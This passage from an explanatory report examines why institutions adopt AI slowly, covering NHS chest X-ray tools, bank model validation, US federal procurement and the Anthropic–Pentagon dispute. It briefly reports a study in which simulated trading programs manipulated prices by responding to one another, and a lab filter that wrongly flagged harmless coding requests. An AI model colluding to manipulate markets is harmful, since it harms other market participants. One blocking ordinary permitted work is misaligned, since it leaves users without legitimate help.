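People who worked on the project told the researchers that a dedicated project manager made a large difference. Someone had to arrange meetings, chase approvals and know whom to call, and where there was no project manager, clinicians did this work on top of their own jobs. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators, the health economist Kevin Herbert says that some trusts moved data managers, IT specialists or even clinicians into the role, and that their inexperience sometimes delayed the start. Herbert also calls the implementation costs modest for a radiology department, but warns that the cost records had gaps. Paying for experienced project managers may therefore have been one of the cheaper ways to speed up deployment.

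Six networks also credited clinical champions, doctors who understood the AI and could guide it through their own hospital's procedures. Networks could share specifications and solutions at weekly national meetings. Dale writes that in the later stages, NHS England expected trusts that were ahead to give their documents to those behind. His article is sponsored and describes his own programme, but the independent evaluators had already seen this kind of sharing in 2024.

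Despite the sharing, the programme did not speed up. Between November 2024 and June 2025, an average of almost three trusts went live each month. From then until July 2026, the average was below two, unless the programme had reached 64 trusts well before Dale mentioned that figure. The most likely explanation is that the trusts with the worst IT or the fewest spare staff came last.

By June 2026, the half of England's trusts outside the original programme had waited nearly three years for an offer of money from the fund. That month the government promised £20 million to bring the X-ray tools to every trust by 2029, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026). Some trusts may have bought a tool on their own while they waited. For the rest, lack of money prevented deployment, and reforming hazard logs would not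 have helped.

### Whether regulatory clearance sets the pace

The delays in this programme came after suppliers had shown that they complied with regulation, so slow regulatory approval, a common explanation for slow medical AI, does not account for them. To bid, a supplier had to be on a national list of approved sellers, which required evidence that it complied with the rules of the UK's medicines and devices regulator. All 16 bidders had therefore met this requirement before the competitions began. Fourteen of them won nothing in the networks studied, and another year or more passed before most hospitals used the two winners' products. Abolishing the regulator's review would not have made any of this happen sooner, unless it had allowed in a better or simpler product that had not yet been cleared.

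The United States has far more cleared products to choose from. In December 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, of which 1,039 were radiology tools, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). The full list had grown to 1,614 entries by 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor. The list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and adds some authorised devices only in later updates.

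Most of these products came through the 510(k) process, a relatively easy route in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version of the list had taken this route. The FDA authorised 253 AI devices in 2024, according to the same analysis, and IntuitionLabs cites an industry count of 295 for 2025. These numbers suggest that American hospitals are not short of cleared radiology software.

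Lists of cleared AI products do not show how much hospitals use them. An entry means that a product may be sold, and it may have many customers or none. Insurance claims and surveys, the two usual ways of measuring use, are both imperfect. Claims cover only the tools that hospitals bill for separately, so they miss software that a radiology department buys from its own budget. In a survey, a hospital may say that it uses AI when only one department has a single tool. The English competitions, which had 16 cleared suppliers and two winners, are a firmer example of the gap between cleared and used products, but they cover one purpose in one country, and the losers may have had customers elsewhere.

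Regulatory clearance could still be the main obstacle for more ambitious products. The tools in the English programme save limited time because a person must still read every image. Software that reported normal X-rays without a human reader could save much more, but it would need permission that the makers of these tools never sought. British rules may change. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reported that a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare published recommendations in September 2026 for giving patients faster access with proportionate safeguards.

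### Whether slow introduction protects patients

Defenders of the slow approach argue that a cleared tool can still fail in hospitals, as Epic's sepsis predictor did, and that a gradual introduction gives hospitals time to find out. Chest X-ray AI now has its own example in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts. The trial tested whether patients got a lung cancer diagnosis sooner if AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*.

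The researchers switched the prioritisation on and off on randomly chosen days and compared 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. Prioritisation made no significant difference to patients. The median wait for a CT scan, the more detailed scan that usually follows a suspicious X-ray, was 53 days with or without it. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Treatment did not start sooner, and doctors found the cancers at similar stages. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for these patients.

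When AI prioritised the X-rays, radiologists reported them in a median of 34 hours, down from 47, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. But the 13 hours saved were lost in later waits, such as those for a CT appointment and a specialist's clinic, so faster X-ray reports did not get these patients diagnosed sooner. NHS guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but hospitals carried out only 477 of the trial's 13,347 CT scans that quickly.

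LungIMPACT partly supports the case for waiting. Eight of the ten networks in the University College London study planned to use AI for prioritisation, and at least 43 trusts had gone live with their tools nine months before the trial's results came out. The long introduction did not stop them, because none of its checks tested whether prioritisation speeds up lung cancer diagnosis, as the trial did. A hazard log or a few weeks of shadow mode can reveal that a tool misreads images or loses data, but not that a faster report doesn't help a patient who then waits seven weeks for a scan. The trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*, while the trusts were judging bids and filling in forms. Waiting for the trial's results would have been more useful than the delay the hospitals had.

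The trial also doesn't show how useful the tools are as a whole, because it tested one product, Qure.ai's qXR, and varied only whether the AI reordered the queue. Staff had the AI's findings on every day of the trial. Some of the results suggest a better use for such software. In 53 patients who turned out to have cancer, the AI had flagged an X-ray on which the radiologist reported nothing abnormal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 when both had judged the image abnormal. A hospital that followed up such disagreements might find some cancers earlier. It would need staff for this, since the AI and the radiologist disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in about a quarter of those disagreements.

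Results from the fund's own hospitals are mixed. In the Nuffield Trust interview, the evaluators report that the AI prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer, where they could measure it, and that hospitals were more likely to deal with suspected cancers within 24 hours than with less urgent images. Some trusts then followed up more patients than before and others fewer, and the evaluators could not establish why. The tools lowered overall costs slightly and improved patients' health negligibly. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt, a risk that testing on X-rays would not have revealed.

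The government is much more positive. Eleven weeks after the trial's publication, the Department of Health and Social Care called the technology "proven" and credited it with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than four million patients. Its main evidence is that the time to analyse the most complex cases fell from eight days to four. Ramsay and colleagues had warned that this before-and-after comparison could mislead, because some hospitals were reorganising their reporting at the same time and had begun to reduce their backlogs before the AI was switched on. Even if the AI caused the whole reduction, that doesn't show that patients were diagnosed sooner, because in LungIMPACT reports were faster but diagnoses were not.

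The harm from the delay depends on which of these results applies. If a trust wanted the tool mainly to reorder X-rays from family doctors, getting it a year late probably did patients very little harm. The delay may have done more harm if radiologists would have used the tool to catch cancers they had missed, but nobody has yet measured how many patients that would have helped.

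## Model approval in banks

Large banks had a process for approving AI long before they used chatbots. For decades they have used statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate potential losses in a crisis, and a faulty model can cost billions. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published SR 11-7, their guidance on controlling this risk. It made model risk management, a bank's process for validating, approving and monitoring the models it relies on, a routine part of supervision. The process suits a credit model much better than a language model from an outside lab. This mismatch seems to affect what banks let AI do more than whether they use it.

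### A credit model's route to approval

Suppose a bank's data team builds a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. It would typically go through these steps:

1. **Inventory.** The team enters the model in the bank's list of all models in development or use. The bank rates how material it is, which depends on its purpose and on how much money its output affects. A model that decides most personal loans rates near the top. One that forecasts visits to a branch might need little more than the entry and an occasional check.
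2. **Development and documentation.** The team records the model's purpose, data, assumptions and known weaknesses. It tests the model on loans that were not in the training data, including loans from later years.
3. **Validation.** Experts who are independent enough to be objective, and senior enough to force changes, look for faults. They might ask whether a model trained in years of low unemployment would cope with a recession.
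4. **Approval.** A committee or senior risk officer decides whether the bank may use the model, perhaps only for small loans or with a person reviewing each refusal.
5. **Monitoring.** Staff keep comparing predictions with what borrowers do, and adjust or rebuild the model if it gets worse.

A credit model is relatively easy to check because validators can compare its predictions with real outcomes. If the model gave each of 10,000 past borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 200 should have defaulted. If 300 did, chance is a poor explanation, because the total would rarely differ from 200 by more than about 30 if defaults were independent. The validators would then have to find out whether the model is wrong or a recession hit many borrowers at once.

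Banks generally validate a model before first using it, so validation can delay the whole project. US regulators allow exceptions for urgent business needs, provided the bank considers limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until it is validated. They set no time limit for any of the steps, and the wait depends largely on the bank, including how many validators it employs and how many other models are waiting.

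### The US guidance of 2011 and its replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the steps above but gives banks more discretion. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas banks can now decide how often to review their models. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

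The regulators left generative AI and agents out of the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to choose suitable controls through their existing risk management. A customer-service agent built on a language model is therefore outside the guidance that covers the same bank's credit model. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

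Banks still had to answer to examiners. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by June regulators were asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

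The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", taken from a recent executive order, to cover ordinary AI as well. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge an AI system by the harm it could do rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

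Under this approach, a bank that wants a customer-service agent might first write down what the agent may do, which data it can reach and when a person must take over. An agent that explains overdraft fees would need fewer controls than one that refunds them. The bank might have an employee approve each refund, or let the agent issue refunds while an employee watches and can stop it. The framework creates no enforceable standards, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may also adjust what they validate and how often when an AI's answers vary or its supplier keeps updating it.

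It is unclear whether the lighter rules will speed up approval. Banks can still use a voluntary list of considerations to anticipate what an examiner might ask, and a cautious risk officer will want an answer ready for each item. The rules could also tighten again. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent limits on criticising banks.

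British experience suggests that lighter rules alone may not change much. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers to find out what slowed their use of AI. Most participants liked the existing British rules, including the 2023 model risk principles, and saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But they also said that their own risk and compliance staff were cautious about AI, which could delay deployment (Bank of England, 2026). Possible reasons included a shortage of people who understand the technology and a wish to be able to fully prove compliance. Participants disagreed about whether so much caution was necessary.

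### Why an outside lab's model is hard to validate

A bank's validators can inspect the data behind its own credit model and retrain the model if necessary, but they can do neither with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. US regulators acknowledge that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but for models within their guidance they still consider it sound practice to understand a supplier's design and development data. A bank that applied this standard to a large language model could only partly meet it. For example, it could not be sure that its test questions were absent from the training data, a problem that worried even OpenAI when it tested Astra.

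The model may also change after the bank has approved it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If a bank needed six months to validate each version, each model would already have a successor by the time the bank approved it. Staying on an older version helps only partly, because a lab can change the safeguards around it. When Fable 5 returned in July, its new filter flagged harmless coding requests more often than before, so a coding tool a bank tested in June might have behaved differently.

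A language model can give different answers to the same question, whereas a typical credit model gives the same applicant the same score every time. An AI agent may answer a question about fees correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. If it makes a serious error in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 500 conversations has a 61% chance of finding none. A bank would need about 3,000 conversations without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Even that rate would mean 1,000 serious errors a month if the agent handled a million conversations. These calculations assume that the test questions resemble those of real customers. The bank may also need to test each new version of the model.

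Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables thought validation would have to change for these reasons. Banks traditionally try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, but several participants considered this unworkable for increasingly complex AI. They suggested more testing and monitoring of the whole system, with limits on what it can do. This approach would suit the customer-service agent better, since the bank can limit refunds to $50 without knowing why the model recommends one.

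Some of the delay with outside models arises largely outside validation. Roundtable participants complained that AI suppliers' uneven understanding of regulated firms' compliance requirements slowed contract talks. Several also said that legally required data protection assessments slowed deployment. Some participants wanted the Bank of England to help create shared minimum standards for suppliers, which might shorten contract talks without weakening any test of the model.

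A bank can negotiate a contract before the lab releases the version the bank will use, but final validation has to wait for that release. If the release is four weeks late, the bank's approval may be four weeks late too. But six months of tests would delay use far more than the late release.

### The official surveys

On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey of AI in British finance. Of the 196 firms that responded, including insurers and investment firms as well as banks, 105 completed the full questionnaire. Of the 196, 86% were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution that different firms took part each time and that the scope changed, so the trend is less certain than it appears.

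The full questionnaire asked firms how much freedom they give their AI agents, and a firm could report more than one kind:

| What the agents can do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

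Most of these firms had therefore approved some kind of agent, but very few let one work largely on its own, so the delay in finance mainly affects more autonomous uses. Only 16% used agents for automated communication with customers. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within the next year.

JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article. Validation is only one possible reason for this caution. The article also describes a study by the Wharton School, a US business school, in which simulated trading programs manipulated prices without communicating, by responding to one another. A bank might validate its own program thoroughly and still miss this problem, because it appears only when several firms' programs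 trade together.

In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, data protection ranked first among regulatory constraints on AI, and the safety and robustness of models ranked first among non-regulatory constraints. In 2026, 40% of respondents named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on AI from outside suppliers, and 34% named limited transparency. These results show which concerns are most common but not how long each one delays deployment, and a common concern may delay each firm by only a week.

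Banks have particular reason to worry about suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网. Relying on assurances is quicker than validating a system independently, but it provides much weaker evidence that the system works.

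US official reports are harder to compare with these surveys because their methods can't establish what share of firms uses AI. The Treasury's December 2024 report on AI in financial services drew on 103 comment letters, and the Government Accountability Office's May 2025 report relied largely on interviews and documents. Cambridge Judge Business School's survey, the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, found the same preference for internal uses as the British survey. Process automation was the most common use, with 79% of firms at least trying it.

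### Auditors and unexplained outputs

Some evidence on how audits affect AI comes from security departments, where AI could help staff anticipate cyberattacks. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) draws on interviews in early 2025 with four people at banks and two consultants, and on 14 survey responses, eight of them from finance. The sample is far too small to show how common a problem is, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. But the interviews show how an unexplained output can keep a tool out of routine use.

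One bank's security officer said that auditors would not accept an AI system's conclusion unless staff could explain how the system had reached it. The leader of another security team said that staff had to justify an AI tool's output in internal compliance reviews before using it to respond to an incident. These demands apply to each decision, so they continue after the bank has approved the tool. An analyst who has to reconstruct the reasoning behind every alert may save little time by using AI.

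Missing documentation caused a related problem. According to one participant, nobody tells staff when a tool was last retrained or how its performance is measured, and without such records they could not defend it in an audit. It seems reasonable to demand this information, because a bank that doesn't know when a model changed can't connect a new error with the change. A demand for a full explanation of every output is harder to justify, because a tool whose warnings are usually right can be useful even if nobody can trace each one through the model, and the bank can check how often they are right.

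Some banks in the study had bought AI features as part of larger security products, then left them disabled or used them only for testing, according to the consultants. The analysts didn't trust the results, and the banks had not fitted the tools into their work. These problems, rather than the lab's release date or the purchase, limited deployment at these banks.

### How two banks introduced assistants

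Morgan Stanley introduced an assistant built on GPT-4 to its financial advisers in September 2023, six months after OpenAI released the model. The bank had begun working with OpenAI's earlier models in 2022 and was already testing the assistant with a few hundred advisers when GPT-4 came out. The assistant helped advisers search about 100,000 of the bank's research reports and other documents. They could check an answer against the source before speaking to a client, so a mistake was less likely to reach anyone outside the bank.

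JPMorgan waited longer to start but then moved quickly. It restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT in February 2023. In August 2024 CNBC reported that more than 60,000 employees had access to the bank's own assistant, LLM Suite, tens of thousands of them having received it in the preceding weeks. The assistant connects staff to outside models, initially OpenAI's, through the bank's own system, under an arrangement that keeps the bank's data out of the models' training. Staff could use it to write emails and reports, which they could read before sending.

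JPMorgan also had to build the system and negotiate with suppliers during the 18 months between the restriction and the report, so that period doesn't show how long validation took. Once the bank had a common system, it could add employees within weeks. It could also change the underlying model without redesigning the whole service, although it would still need to test the replacement. A bank with such a system is more likely to notice a lab's release delay because its own preparations take less time.

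### Costly errors and paperwork

JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012 show why validation matters. The bank lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives traded in London. Its internal investigation found that a new model had understated the positions' risk, partly because a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The trades caused the losses, but a correct model might have alerted managers earlier.

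The same case shows that formal approval can offer little protection. JPMorgan's model reviewers approved the model in January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 was published. The investigation found that the reviewers had been under pressure to hurry and may have been more willing to overlook flaws that were already apparent. A few more weeks of careful work might have prevented a very expensive mistake, but more documentation of the model's theory would probably not have revealed the faulty spreadsheet.

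The 2026 British survey gives some support to critics who think validation mainly produces paperwork. Of the firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leaks or periodic reviews of their systems. Some firms may have had only low-risk tools that needed little monitoring, but the gap is large for an industry that relies heavily on outside models.

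Validation is easiest to justify for models whose errors a bank can count, such as the credit model, and for agents that can move money. It is harder to justify spending months trying to explain the inner workings of an assistant that drafts emails. The OCC's emphasis on consequences could reduce that work if risk officers trust examiners to apply it.

Slow approval also creates a safety risk. Karaosman and colleagues found that some employees in finance used public language models despite their institutions' restrictions. While a bank spends a year reviewing an assistant, its staff may already be using a public one without the data protection or monitoring that the review was meant to secure.

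## AI purchasing by the US government

A US federal agency that wants its staff to use ChatGPT must sign a contract and approve the security of the cloud service that ChatGPT runs on. Until 2025, the security approval alone could take years. The government then shortened the security review and got AI labs to sell their chatbots for $1 or less. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model when it broke with the company in early 2026 over what the military could use the model for.

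### How an agency comes to use an AI service

An agency that buys a chatbot or a similar service normally has to deal with four sets of requirements, some of them in parallel:

1. **Security authorisation of the cloud service.** The supplier goes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. Reviewers check how the service encrypts data, controls access and repairs flaws. The requirements rise with the harm that a breach could cause.
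2. **Authority to operate.** A senior official at the agency signs a document accepting the remaining risk of using the service. Agencies can reuse FedRAMP's evidence, but each makes its own decision.
3. **Purchasing rules.** The Federal Acquisition Regulation generally requires agencies to let suppliers compete, with simpler procedures for small orders. Agencies can save time by ordering through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts with terms that GSA has already negotiated.
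4. **AI rules.** The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued two memos on AI in April 2025. One requires extra checks for "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets benefits. The agency must test it before use, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The other memo covers purchasing. It tells agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent. In December 2025 OMB added contract requirements on the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models.

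Agencies can skip most of the high-impact checks for a chatbot that summarises reports, but not for AI that assesses disability claims. FedRAMP treats both uses the same way because it examines the security of the service rather than the quality of its answers, so a long wait for FedRAMP doesn't show that officials doubt the AI.

### Authorisation times before and after the reform

FedRAMP (2025) says it was in crisis when the 2025 fiscal year began in October 2024. It had authorised only a little over 350 services in 13 years. Nearly 90 were waiting, and it planned to complete 50 that year. A new supplier also needed an agency to sponsor its application, and an industry group that FedRAMP quotes wrote that many agencies found it difficult to sponsor even one new service a year.

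The table compares waits before and after the reform. The old figure for major changes comes from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members wanted faster approval. The figure for the 20x pilot comes from FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026).

| | Before the reform | Since the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Final FedRAMP review | More than 1 year, sometimes almost 2 | Under 30 days by September 2025 |
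| Whole process for a new supplier | 2 to 3 years, if it found a sponsor | Under 2 months for some pilot participants, about 4 months for ChatGPT |
| Major change to an approved service | 4 to 12 months | No advance approval, if the supplier adopts the new rules |

The new times for the whole process probably leave out some of the supplier's preparation, so the improvement is smaller than the table suggests.

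Two changes described by FedRAMP better explain the faster reviews. From December 2024 it put nearly all its staff to work on the backlog, and its board let reviewers concentrate on giving agencies enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk. Much of the old delay therefore came from a shortage of reviewers and an unrealistic standard. GSA (2025) instead credited FedRAMP 20x, a new route to authorisation that it had announced in March 2025, but 20x had produced only four authorisations by July, when FedRAMP as a whole had completed 114 in the fiscal year. It is unknown whether the faster reviews miss more security problems.

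The 20x route could matter more in the long run. Suppliers used to describe their security in long documents. Under 20x they provide measurable evidence, much of it automated, such as login records showing that every employee uses two-factor authentication. They also no longer need a sponsor.

The reform itself was late. In September 2025 FedRAMP expected to open 20x to all suppliers of low- and moderate-risk services by the end of March 2026. It published the final rules in June and planned to open the moderate level, now called Class C, on 31 August (FedRAMP, 2026). About two months later, the AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). The certification let GSA and the Department of Agriculture use its product. Nearly 100 other products had begun the process, including some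 from Anthropic.

### ChatGPT's route into government

OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations, in August 2023. Two years later FedRAMP created a fast track for chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a supplier had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months and show either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's chief information officers. ChatGPT joined the list on 2 September 2025, according to FedRAMP's changelog.

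OpenAI planned to finish the low-risk authorisation by early November, according to the fast track's official page. FedRAMP's marketplace lists ChatGPT as certified from 9 January 2026, 129 days after it joined the fast track and about two months later than planned. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November could account for up to six weeks of the delay. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced authorisation at the moderate level, which lets agencies use ChatGPT with more sensitive information.

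The product was certified more than two years after its launch, but it would be wrong to blame FedRAMP for the whole delay, because OpenAI has not said when it first tried to get ChatGPT authorised. Agencies could also use OpenAI's models without ChatGPT, through a Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorised. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. The slow reviews evidently didn't stop agencies from adopting generative AI, but the reviews did favour suppliers that were already approved.

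The wait was much shorter for later models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached the government version of ChatGPT on 4 August 2026 (Kelley 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). Government users got them 26 days after other customers, a wait twice as long as the limited preview that had delayed the general release. If a new model had counted as a major change under the old rules, agencies might have waited until winter. For an agency that had already approved ChatGPT, 26 days is short enough that a delay of a few weeks at the lab would make a noticeable difference.

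### Chatbots for a dollar

In August 2025 GSA made three agreements under OneGov, a programme through which it negotiates prices for the whole government. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026), an explainer on the deals, lists $1 per agency for ChatGPT, $1 for Claude and $0.47 per agency for Google's Gemini. These prices removed licence costs as an obstacle and simplified buying, since agencies can usually make purchases of up to $15,000 without seeking competing quotes.

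Agencies still had to approve the security of what they bought. ChatGPT received FedRAMP certification 156 days after its $1 deal began, which delayed use at agencies that waited for it, even though price was no longer an obstacle. An agency could approve the product on its own authority before then, but it would have had to do more of the security review itself.

It is hard to tell how much the low prices increased use. GSA says the deals reach about 3.5 million federal employees, which is close to the government's entire civilian and active-duty military workforce. That figure probably counts everyone who could get access, including many who may never have opened a chatbot. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reports GSA's savings for OneGov, which also covers other software. Token Runner notes that GSA calculates savings against list prices.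 This overstates the benefit, because few agencies would have bought a chatbot for every employee at full price.

FedRAMP's marketplace lists a single agency authorisation for ChatGPT, but in November FedRAMP acknowledged that it lacked the data to show how widely agencies were using products from its 20x pilot.

Cost may become a bigger obstacle now that the introductory prices are ending. Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has charged agencies by use at a 50% discount, under an agreement that runs to the end of 2028. *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that there is no minimum order and that OpenAI must give GSA data on use, which may finally show how much agencies use the product. Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40% discount. Google, however, extended its $0.47 deal again in November, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

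Charging by use makes budgets less predictable. Under the $1 deals, an agency paid the same however much its staff used the chatbot, but now each additional task adds to the bill. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes a Forrester analyst who warns that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. A cautious budget office might limit how many people get access.

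### Paperwork, money or doubts about AI

Before the 2025 reform, the longest documented wait for new suppliers was FedRAMP's security review, which took two to three years even for a free product. It is less clear what the longest wait is now, because FedRAMP review takes weeks or months and nobody publishes how long agencies take to grant their own authority to operate. An agency with a slow security office could still take a year to approve a service that FedRAMP reviewed in a month.

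There is less evidence that doubts about AI caused the delays, at least for office assistants. FedRAMP prioritized chatbots at the request of the chief information officers, which suggests that many agencies wanted them. Doubts may matter more for high-impact uses, where OMB's rules require tests and human oversight. An agency could give all its staff ChatGPT and still spend a year deciding whether to use AI to help judge benefit claims.

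The security reviews protect against real dangers, but an authorised service can still be breached. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into email accounts at the State and Commerce departments through Microsoft's cloud, which had FedRAMP authorisation. Microsoft later traced the attack to a stolen signing key. A longer description of the company's security policies would probably not have prevented this, so the case supports FedRAMP 20x's emphasis on continuous evidence more than the old paperwork.

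### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude was the first frontier model to run on the military's classified networks. The two sides then negotiated the terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

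Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's position in a statement on 26 February 2026. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He also argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost any American's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance that worried him. He added that, to Anthropic's knowledge, neither limit had hindered the military's use of Claude.

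The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do. Commanders cannot negotiate with a supplier during an operation, and a vague limit might cover something nobody foresaw when they signed the contract. On this view, Congress and other elected officials should set the rules for war, and a company that dislikes them should not sell to the military.

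Both arguments have some force. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to refuse a contract that includes Anthropic's limits. It is a weaker reason for what the Pentagon did next, since the department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else.

On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. The designation goes further than cancelling a contract because it also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. President Trump ordered all other federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies.

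### The court cases

The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In San Francisco, it won a temporary order in March that suspended both Trump's instruction to other agencies and the designation under one of the laws. On 27 August the same judge ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

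The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a national-security risk. The conservative commentator Eastman welcomed the ruling in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026) as confirmation that the Pentagon does not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

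The two rulings concern different laws, so they do not strictly contradict each other. For the military, though, only the second has much practical effect, because either designation keeps Claude out even if the other is removed. In September the Pentagon also reaffirmed that its ban covers Mythos. This part of the ban probably hurts the military most, since Mythos was ahead of its competitors in cybersecurity when it appeared in April. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September should have reduced the loss, if military security teams could access it.

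On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motives, and that Hegseth did not provide the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and even a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins. The ban was still in force at the beginning of December.

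### Where the work went

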